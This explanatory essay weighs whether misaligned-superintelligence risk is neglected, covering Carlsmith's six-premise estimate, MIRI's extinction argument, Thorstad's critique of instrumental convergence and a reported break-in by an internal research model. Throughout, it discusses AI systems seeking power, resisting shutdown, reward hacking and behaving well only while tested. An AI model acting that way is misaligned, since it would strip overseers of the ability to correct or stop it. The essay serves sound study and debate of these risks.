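# Are the risks of misaligned superintelligence neglected relative to their severity?

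## The claim and what would count as neglect

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including science, strategy, persuasion and the design of further AI systems. Nobody has built one, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. Some researchers, campaigners and heads of those companies believe such a system could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. Many of them also say governments and developers do far too little to prevent this. Critics answer that the danger is speculative or overstated, and some think it already gets more attention than it deserves.

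### Misalignment, loss of control and existential risk

Most of the worry concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) repeats an example from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine told to keep humans "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". This would follow the instruction literally but defeat its purpose.

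The example is hypothetical and exaggeratedly simple. The argument for catastrophe has to establish, among other premises, that a very capable machine would do what its owners said rather than what they meant. But a mild version of this gap exists in current systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that today's models tend to "reward hack", or score well on an objective in a way the developers did not want.

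A misaligned system is a faulty product as long as its owners can correct it or switch it off. The fault becomes a possible catastrophe for everyone only if humans lose control of the system, meaning they can no longer correct or stop it.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second category includes a civilisation that survives but can never recover or advance. To explain why existential risks stand apart, Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only extinction prevents everything that could have come afterwards.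 Most people think the reverse. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it, at least 10^16 future lives are at stake. The number is much smaller, though still enormous, if only people now alive are counted.

None of this bears on how likely the risk is. Bostrom judges a risk's seriousness by its scope, severity and probability. A risk can rank highest in both scope and severity and still be extremely improbable.

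### The neglect claim

The claim of neglect bundles together a view about the hazard, a view about governments and a view about companies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, makes the most forceful statement of the hazard. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build such a system with anything like present understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The claim that the risk is neglected can hold even if extinction is much less likely than that. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

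MIRI contends that the speed of AI progress has caught governments "flat-footed". Scher and colleagues make the complaint more precise by comparing AI with fields such as the nuclear industry. They say societies routinely adopt strict safeguards in those fields against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

The charge against companies is that competition makes them skimp on safety. Scher and colleagues describe the developers as stuck in a collective action problem, because if only the cautious ones stop, the others carry on. They report that Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would go on without him.

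MIRI is an advocate in this dispute, and Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to stop superintelligence from being built, so these passages are best read as a clear statement of a position. It is also easier to accept some parts of the claim and reject others than advocates tend to suggest. Someone could think catastrophe fairly likely but deny that governments neglect it, because they believe nothing governments could do today would help. It is also possible to think extinction very unlikely and still conclude that commercial rivalry leads developers to test their products badly.

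### From Good to the 2025 statement

The idea is older than the AI industry. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) foresaw a machine capable of designing a better one, which would set off an "explosion" ending in either utopia or the extermination of the human race. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is hopeful, opening with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good added that the machine would be humanity's last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition later writers often omit when they quote him.

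Good later reversed himself. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat recounts finding a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 but never read out. In it, Good suspected that the word "survival" in his old opening line should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The note records one man's change of mind and gives no argument for it, but it shows that competition was part of the worry long before the present companies existed.

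Unlike Good, Bostrom complained of neglect. In the 2013 paper, he counted academic papers on various topics and found it "striking" how few dealt with existential risk. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the case about AI at length. In a review, Brundage judged that Bostrom had demolished the assumption that the future risks of AI need no serious attention today. He also reported that researchers remained unconvinced by the book's picture of a sudden leap in machine intelligence. Among them was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who suspected that intelligence might run into a "wall" of complexity. Money had also begun to arrive, with Musk giving $10 million for research on keeping such systems safe.

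By 2023 Bengio had changed his mind. He signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center meant the statement to publicize how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and it did. But the statement includes no estimate of the probability of extinction or of how much to spend on reducing it.

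Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, went much further than the 2023 sentence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues summarise its thesis as the claim that superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques would lead to human extinction. A reader who puts the risk at one in twenty could sign the 2023 sentence and still reject the book's thesis.

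On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The institute soon reported almost 65,000 signatures, and its website later listed 134,015. The signatories ranged from Bengio and Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

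The Institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current unregulated development. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, inferred from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, since a person can want some regulation without objecting to a race.

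### Three meanings of neglect

Calling a problem neglected can simply mean that few people work on it. This sense is the easiest to check and the least informative, because a small problem deserves a small effort. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts annual spending at about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on factory farming. This more than thousandfold difference does not by itself show whether either sum is too small.

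Campaigners more often compare one risk with another. The 2023 statement places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Scher and colleagues compare it with the nuclear industry. A comparison is more informative than a total alone, but any error in the benchmark carries over to the conclusion. If governments spend far too little on pandemics, work on AI risk could receive the same amount and still be underfunded. The result also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to look more pressing than a broad one, such as "global health".

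In the remaining sense, a risk is neglected if it receives less effort than its probability, severity and reducibility would justify. This sense best fits "neglected relative to their severity", because whether a response is proportionate depends on more than severity. For example, 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of global ill health to ageing and notes that only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing its physical causes. One reason is that many scientists think the problem is very hard. If they are right, the small effort may be roughly proportionate, despite how much suffering ageing causes.

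Answering the better question takes more information. Someone has to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, how much would be lost (and whether people not yet born count towards the loss), how much of the risk extra effort would remove, and what that effort would require giving up. The last of these depends heavily on the remedy. A research grant requires only its face value in money, whereas Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Existing effort is the only relevant quantity that anyone can count, and even that count is rough.

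Economic theory gives one reason to expect a shortfall in protection from existential catastrophe. Such protection is a global public good. Each country is tempted to leave the cost to others because it benefits whether or not it pays. Bostrom adds that most of the beneficiaries do not exist yet, so even a world government would capture only a small fraction of the value. But theory alone cannot establish whether there is a shortfall in a particular case, or how big it is.

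### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A common way to organise the estimate began with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic researcher, around 2013. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. It splits the good that an extra dollar does into three ratios:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

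The three ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels the intermediate units and leaves good done per dollar. Neglectedness in this formula depends only on how much money a field already has, because an extra dollar is a large percentage increase for a field with little money and a tiny one for a field with a lot. It therefore reflects the amount of existing effort, and only the whole product helps show whether that effort is too small.

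Two invented fields show how far apart these can be.

| | Growing field | Tiny field |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | $200 million, up from $100 million | $1 million |
| Annual value of solving the whole problem | $1 trillion | $50 million |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 1% | 1% |
| Benefit of doubling | $10 billion | $500,000 |
| Cost of doubling | $200 million | $1 million |
| Benefit per extra dollar | $50 | $0.50 |

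The growing field is still badly neglected, even though its budget has just doubled. If every doubling solved another 1% of the problem, spending would have to reach $10 billion a year before the next doubling only broke even. The tiny field already has too much money, though its budget is two hundred times smaller. If doubling the larger budget would instead solve only 0.001% of the problem, it would cost $200 million and bring a benefit of $10 million. The growing field would then no longer be neglected, although the danger would be just as great.

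The example assumes that each doubling produces the same share of progress. 80,000 Hours thinks this pattern of diminishing returns is the most likely one because people take the best opportunities first. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that the method ignores how steeply returns diminish, and that it fails for problems where progress does little good until the whole solution is in place. Making a superintelligence safe might be such a problem, if a method that works nine-tenths of the way prevents no harm. In that case, examining directly what extra money would achieve is more useful than inferring it from the size of the field.

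The size of the existing effort depends on what one counts. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the work of people who set out to solve the problem, and accounts for others' unintended contributions in its estimate of tractability. This choice matters for AI because a company that makes its product more reliable for paying customers may or may not be reducing the risk of catastrophe.

### Attention, money and binding action

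"Effort" can mean attention, money or binding action, and each can change without the others. Attention consists of statements, books, news coverage and speeches. Money pays for researchers, equipment and inspectors. Binding action means rules that a developer or a government cannot drop when they become inconvenient. The 2025 statement collected 134,015 signatures, but signing it required almost nothing of the signers. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty would put a similar prohibition into force, acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

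A claim that these risks are neglected has to specify what is in short supply. A risk could get plenty of attention but too little funding, or ample funding but no law requiring anyone to act on what researchers find. More attention or funding is also not always better. Bostrom feared that new money for existential risk would go to relatively minor dangers that are easy to study within established disciplines. He also warned that alarm about speculative threats could be used to excuse aggression, or costly and oppressive security bureaucracies.

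Judging whether the risk is neglected has to begin with whether the argument from misalignment to catastrophe is coherent, whether the evidence makes it more than speculation, and how probable informed people think the outcome is. Those answers determine how much effort is justified, which can then be compared with the people and money actually at work. The conduct of governments comes next, followed by how competition affects developers and whether they have cut corners. The complaint that the risk gets too much attention belongs near the end, because assessing it requires some idea of how large the risk is and what the attention displaces.

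## Checking the argument from misalignment to catastrophe

The argument for catastrophe requires several claims to be true. Someone has to build very capable AI systems, and those systems have to act as agents, making and carrying out plans to reach goals. The goals have to differ from the ones people intended. Gaining power has to help the systems reach those goals, they have to succeed in gaining it, and humanity has to be unable to recover.

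This reasoning about power is one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk that Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review in *Artificial Intelligence*. Carlsmith (2021) set it out as six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and assigned a probability to each. He wrote the report while working on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker.

### Carlsmith's six premises

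The systems Carlsmith describes outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and understand the world well enough to recognize what they would gain from power over people. This is a less demanding standard than superintelligence, since such a system might still be worse than a person at many other tasks. Carlsmith set his deadline at 2070 so that he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether the claims were true.

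| Premise | Probability if the premises above it hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
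| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Raising both alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 56% would bring the total to just above 10%.

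Carlsmith's reasons for doubt are as useful as the numbers. The incentives premise could fail if collections of narrow tools perform most tasks without planning as a single agent. Carlsmith expects perfect safety to be very difficult, but his alignment premise is about whether a system seeks power in the circumstances it actually meets. Developers can restrict those circumstances, and ordinary testing should expose many problems. But a company may misjudge the safety of a profitable system, or release it despite the danger because it expects a rival to release one.

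Carlsmith sets the damage in his power-seeking premise at about a trillion dollars, or roughly six Hurricane Katrinas. That is still very far from the end of human control, so he gives disempowerment only a 40% probability. He also expects smaller accidents to come first and thinks people would have some chance of responding to them.

Carlsmith admits that he has thought little about the last premise. One could reject it by arguing that sufficiently intelligent systems would converge on good goals, so losing power to them would not be a disaster. He thinks this is unlikely. For example, if programmers build a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not give it the goal of winning.

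### How far the product moves

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment have the lowest probabilities and so the most room to rise. Holding the other four premises at Carlsmith's values gives these totals:

| Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 40% | 10.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 20.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 32.1% |

Two seemingly moderate differences of opinion can therefore change the total by a factor of sixteen. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

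Feasibility affects the total less than the public argument about timing would suggest. Raising the probability that these systems will exist by 2070 from 65% to 100% raises the total only from 5.1% to 7.9%. In practice, the other estimates would probably change too, because Carlsmith counted the five decades before 2070 as a long time to make progress on alignment, and anyone who expects the systems within ten years can't count on most of that time.

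### Whether long chains understate the risk

A long chain of premises can make almost anything look improbable. People hesitate to assign a probability above about 90% to any claim about the future. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%, and twelve multiply to 28%. Splitting the same argument into more premises therefore lowers the estimate, even though nothing about the world has changed.

It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where AI systems have already seized enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage, existing safeguards have evidently failed, and a 40% chance of disempowerment might look low. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the product of his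 probabilities as a lower bound, to which he would add a percentage point or two.

As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original estimate. As he concedes, the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. But he points out that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to happen.

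*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the more basic objection that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because asking only how to avoid catastrophe biases readers towards low estimates. Safety and catastrophe each tend to look unlikely when described as a series of requirements. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that lasting safety requires a working method of alignment, its adoption by every serious developer, and no later lapse, and that each has an 80% chance if the ones before it succeed. The chance of safety is then only 51%, which leaves a 49% risk.

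Carlsmith restated his premises in positive terms, but this does not answer the complaint, because the new version just negates the same six premises, and humanity is still safe if any one of the originals fails. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about his report, noted that a 5% risk means 95% confidence in no such disaster by 2070, and thought this far too confident.

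Carlsmith also sees reasons to think the risk may be lower. Very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. The dispute depends on whether catastrophe requires an unusual run of failures or would happen unless people did something unusual to prevent it, which more arithmetic cannot settle.

### Catastrophe as the default

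MIRI takes the second view. Its research leaders put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. For the probabilities of six premises to multiply to 90%, each would need to be about 98%. MIRI argues that each step is the normal result of building superintelligence with current methods, rather than multiplying probabilities in this way.

MIRI considers it nearly certain that AI will not stop at the human level. It points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that adding hardware is far easier than enlarging a brain. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed every human player of the board game Go after three days of training, without seeing a human game. Go is well suited to this kind of training, though, because a program can play against itself endlessly and always learn who won, while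 most scientific questions don't provide such clear feedback.

MIRI considers it nearly as certain that a superintelligence would act as a goal-directed agent, because it regards solving problems over long periods as essentially the same thing as pursuing goals. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks them but never stops trying to win. Similarly, a machine can finish a year-long engineering project only if it keeps working towards the result when its plans fail. This is a good argument that such a system would be persistent, but it leaves open whether the system must pursue one fixed goal across every task or could pursue each assignment only until it is done.

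The argument depends most on the claim that the goals would be wrong. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a huge network until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it, and they understand little of what results. MIRI separates choosing a safe goal from getting any chosen goal into the system, and considers the second problem more fundamental. It compares training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food.

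The comparison with evolution supports the claim that a trained system's goals can drift from the target, but it does not show how far they would drift. Most people still want to stay alive and raise children, and MIRI itself says that machine learning is much less random than natural selection. Carlsmith calls such comparisons somewhat sobering but notes that people can control many parts of how they build AI systems. MIRI answers that a partial match would not be enough, because a superintelligence with only some human goals might pursue those in ways that thwart the others.

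Finally, MIRI thinks that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people without hating them. It could use the matter and energy they depend on, remove them as possible rivals, or make the planet uninhabitable with waste heat from its construction projects. Some optimists reply that it would keep humans alive to trade with them, since even a superior producer can gain from trade with an inferior one. MIRI points out that trade stops protecting the weaker side when the stronger side would gain more by taking over, much as humans stopped feeding and housing horses in exchange for work after inventing the car.

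### Instrumental convergence and its critics

Much of this argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems stops proving them when someone switches it off, and it proves more with extra computers. It therefore has a reason to stay on and acquire computers, even if nobody gave it those goals. It also has a reason to resist changes to its original goal, because it would prove fewer theorems with a new one.

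Carlsmith thinks the danger from misaligned superintelligence differs from other industrial accidents because the system could try to spread. Nuclear contamination is also hard to contain, but it has no goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people use the instrumental convergence thesis to defend claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power raises the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The argument for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that many such agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

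Thorstad objects to inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful, and above all to inferring that the agent will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals does not sacrifice all the others for something that would help with one.

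Misalignment might supply the missing step, since a badly misaligned agent would lack those other concerns. Thorstad grants that some misalignment is likely, but a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned and nearly harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system has to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that it outweighs everything else.

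The usual examples fall well short of this, and many involve very simple systems. One program was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, and it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand morality and instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

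The GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence because, as MIRI's essay points out, an AI system can answer an ethics test correctly without having human values. A system waiting for a chance to seize power would give the same answer. What a system does when it can act is better evidence about its goals than what it says in conversation.

### Proving that agents seek power

Some researchers have tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power an agent has in a state s as:

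Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in the present state, and V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent could collect from there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. E averages over the different rewards the agent might care about, so power here means the ability to get whatever one turns out to want.

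A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent that cares about the long run can either shut down, which is a single permanent state, or enter a room with three states and settle in whichever it likes best. If we assign four different rewards to the four states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the orderings, so staying on is better in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the futures open to an agent after one choice include a copy of those open after another, the choice with more futures is better in at least as many orderings as the alternative is.

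One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also tend to seize resources at others' expense. An agent could want power in their sense in order to save the whales.

He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a vast network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. The theorem would then imply that most agents choose Dreamland. Either this simple change would make AI safe, or an intelligent agent would see that the many states are much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

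The remaining objection, and the most damaging, is that the share of orderings that favour an outcome is not the probability that a real system will favour it. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would give him a robber's values, but his upbringing did not assign his values at random, and training does not assign an AI system's values at random either.

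This also counts against MIRI, which compares the possible goals of a superintelligence to lottery tickets, most of them losing. A defender can reply that the argument need not assume goals are drawn at random. Training selects systems whose behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour while people are watching. The argument then depends on how many of the goals that survive training are dangerous, which cannot be settled by a theorem about all possible goals.

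Defenders also have a reply that Thorstad does less to anticipate. He asks them to show that a wide range of agents would pursue catastrophic power, but Carlsmith's premise requires only that some of the systems in use do so. Their efforts can add up to catastrophe even if no single system aims to rule the world. However, if only a few systems seek power, people can use the well-behaved majority against them, which should lower the probability of disempowerment.

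Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, so his paper doesn't prove that superintelligence would be safe. It does show that instrumental convergence alone is not enough to make the case for catastrophe. The thesis explains how a badly chosen goal could threaten everyone, but proponents still have to show that a superintelligence's goals would be bad enough to do so.

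### Rapid self-improvement

I. J. Good's "explosion" of machine intelligence would make all of this harder to correct. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the mechanism as a loop in which AI systems help with AI research, the research produces better systems, and those systems help more. The loop could involve improvements in software, chip quality, and chip manufacturing capacity. The work coding agents already do in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of it.

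Such a loop need not accelerate. Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's research ability takes a year. If each further doubling is 1.5 times as hard to achieve as the last, the improved system needs nine months for the next one and under seven for the one after. In theory, an endless series of doublings would then fit into four years. If each doubling is three times as hard, the intervals grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27, and the loop slows down. Whether the loop accelerates therefore depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and we can't infer that rate from the fact that AI helps with research.

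Sceptics also object, Rendall and colleagues report, that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. MIRI imagines superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people and so make two hundred years of progress a week. But it concedes that testing would slow them down. If a tenth of a project's time goes on experiments that can't be sped up, thinking 10,000 times faster finishes the project only about ten times sooner.

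MIRI replies that good thinkers find ways to test less. Software engineers try several designs a day, while space probe designers plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. If better planning cut those experiments to a tenth of their length, the project would finish about a hundred times sooner. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments much faster than human-scale equipment.

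The space probe example works because physicists already know the laws governing its flight. Simulations are a poorer substitute for experiments where theory is weak, as in much of biology. Still, the objection counts more strongly against two hundred years of progress a week than against the danger to people. Even a rival that developed technology ten times faster than everyone else would be extremely dangerous within a decade.

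A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that the confidence in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay depends on a very fast transition to superintelligence. If people first had three years to work with systems near human ability, the commenter argued, it would be much harder to say whether AI would take over. This is a fair criticism of an estimate above 90%.

Slow progress does not remove the danger either, and Carlsmith's argument depends little on an intelligence explosion. He expects that a safe system may cost more or do less than a risky one. That would put cautious developers at a disadvantage, and failures could keep getting worse even though everyone could see them.

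### One chance to get it right

People usually make technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that this is impossible with an existential catastrophe, because nobody can learn from the mistake. MIRI says that developers would have to solve many problems on the "first critical try".

Taken literally, the point is true of anything irreversible, not just AI. The important question is whether people would learn enough from the failures they survive to prevent one they would not survive. Carlsmith expects a good number of warnings before any very large failure. He also expects developers to watch for deception, and says companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

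MIRI doubts that the lessons would transfer, because a system that cannot take over is in a fundamentally different situation from one that can. Its good behaviour may reveal little about what it would do if it could take over. MIRI compares relying on such evidence to judging whether a candidate would abuse power by watching them play a board game. Any system clever enough to be dangerous could also behave well until it had an opportunity to take over.

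That reply depends on the system already having long-term goals and hiding them successfully. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but requires fairly specific conditions, since the system has to care about what happens after its release and escape detection. If those conditions hold, passing more tests offers little reassurance. Otherwise, early failures should be informative, though people would still have to act on them.

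### The premises that carry the disagreement

Setting feasibility, incentives and catastrophe all to 100% would only double Carlsmith's original total, to 10.4%. The other three premises, alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment, matter far more. With the first three at their original values, setting these to 95% each gives a total of 42%, and setting them to 10% each gives about one in 2,000.

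These three opinions are related. Anyone who thinks that training leaves systems with badly wrong goals will also expect more of them to seek power, so Thorstad's critique bears on both premises. Disempowerment depends more on how fast abilities grow and whether people can learn from early failures. Someone could agree with MIRI about the goals and still expect humans to keep control if they thought progress would be slow and the warnings clear.

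Researchers can investigate parts of this argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system that behaves well only during testing needs this knowledge, and researchers can check for it long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

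## Judging whether the risk is speculative

Critics who call the danger from superintelligence speculative can mean that nobody could test the claim, that the technology is too far off to matter yet, that nothing like it has happened, or that the probability is too small to act on. Someone can hold one of these views without the others. For example, no asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, but astronomers can still calculate whether a particular asteroid is on course to do so.

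### Whether anyone could test the claim

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm funds AI companies, called the belief in AI catastrophe unscientific. He asked what its testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it.

This is a fair criticism of some versions of the claim. If people treat misbehaviour as proof that a system is dangerous, and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something, no observation could count against the danger. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also sets a standard that no test could meet. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because guaranteeing safety would require enormously complex software to run for a century or more without a bug. Nobody could promise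 that for any complex technology. His argument shows that safety cannot be guaranteed, which is a much weaker claim than that catastrophe is likely.

The case for catastrophe consists of smaller claims, and researchers can investigate many of them. Koçak and colleagues studied where optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree. They used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. On average, 40% of the underlying disagreements in a pair were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values.

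Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues did not try to judge who was right. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that check did not cover how disagreements were sorted into types. Still, the result counts against Andreessen's complaint, because research can narrow a disagreement about causes and many of the forecasts will eventually prove right or wrong.

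His question about falsification also has a reasonable answer. The risk would look considerably smaller if developers gave increasingly capable agents long tasks and real opportunities to exceed their instructions, the agents consistently stopped when they should, and researchers could show that the agents were not hiding anything. Evidence that cheating grows more ambitious as systems improve would make the risk look larger.

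### Whether the technology is far off

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known argument for patience. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that an invention has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to rearrange their work around it, which usually takes decades. Society would therefore have time to notice problems and adapt. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed AI was boring or unimportant.

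Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if we do not know whether its true probability is zero and more research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a chance of a few per cent of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled the impact out. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category. Under this definition, the fact that a risk is speculative is a reason to investigate it. They favour research that reduces the uncertainty, along with measures that make society more resilient whichever forecast turns out to be right.

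Slow adoption protects well against harms that spread as people use a product, but less well against an accident inside a laboratory. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, described below, was an internal research system that OpenAI never intended to release. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that the damage was limited and that ordinary security eventually stopped the break-in, but that is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do.

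Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, argues that AI can't be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells the technology. His argument depends mostly on his forecast, so someone who expects slower progress has no reason to accept his conclusion.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because learning to predict text does not teach a system to understand the physical world adequately or plan in it. He also expects problems from more capable systems to be manageable. In the reconstruction by Koçak and colleagues, he predicts that superintelligence will emerge gradually and that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He thinks people will develop countermeasures, as they always have. For example, if an AI system tries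 to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will block it, much as a filter blocks spam.

LeCun still thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown, according to a November 2026 report by TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster. He considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because he expects people to get nearly all their information through AI.

The objection to language models concerns one route to superintelligence. If LeCun is right, the danger may arrive later, but a different design would not automatically be safe. He has spent years working on designs that he hopes will succeed where language models fail. A system also doesn't need human-level understanding of the physical world to do damage through a computer, for example by hacking, which Carlsmith counts among the abilities that bring power.

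LeCun's argument about countermeasures addresses the danger more directly, since it implies that people would recover from early failures. Spam filters improved through repeated failures, none of which was fatal. He and Yampolskiy disagree about whether defenses could improve the same way against a system that could prevent people from recovering.

### Misbehaviour in controlled experiments

No AI system has ever taken power from humanity, so people who call the risk speculative are right that it is unprecedented. Researchers can still look for milder forms of the behavior that the argument for the risk predicts.

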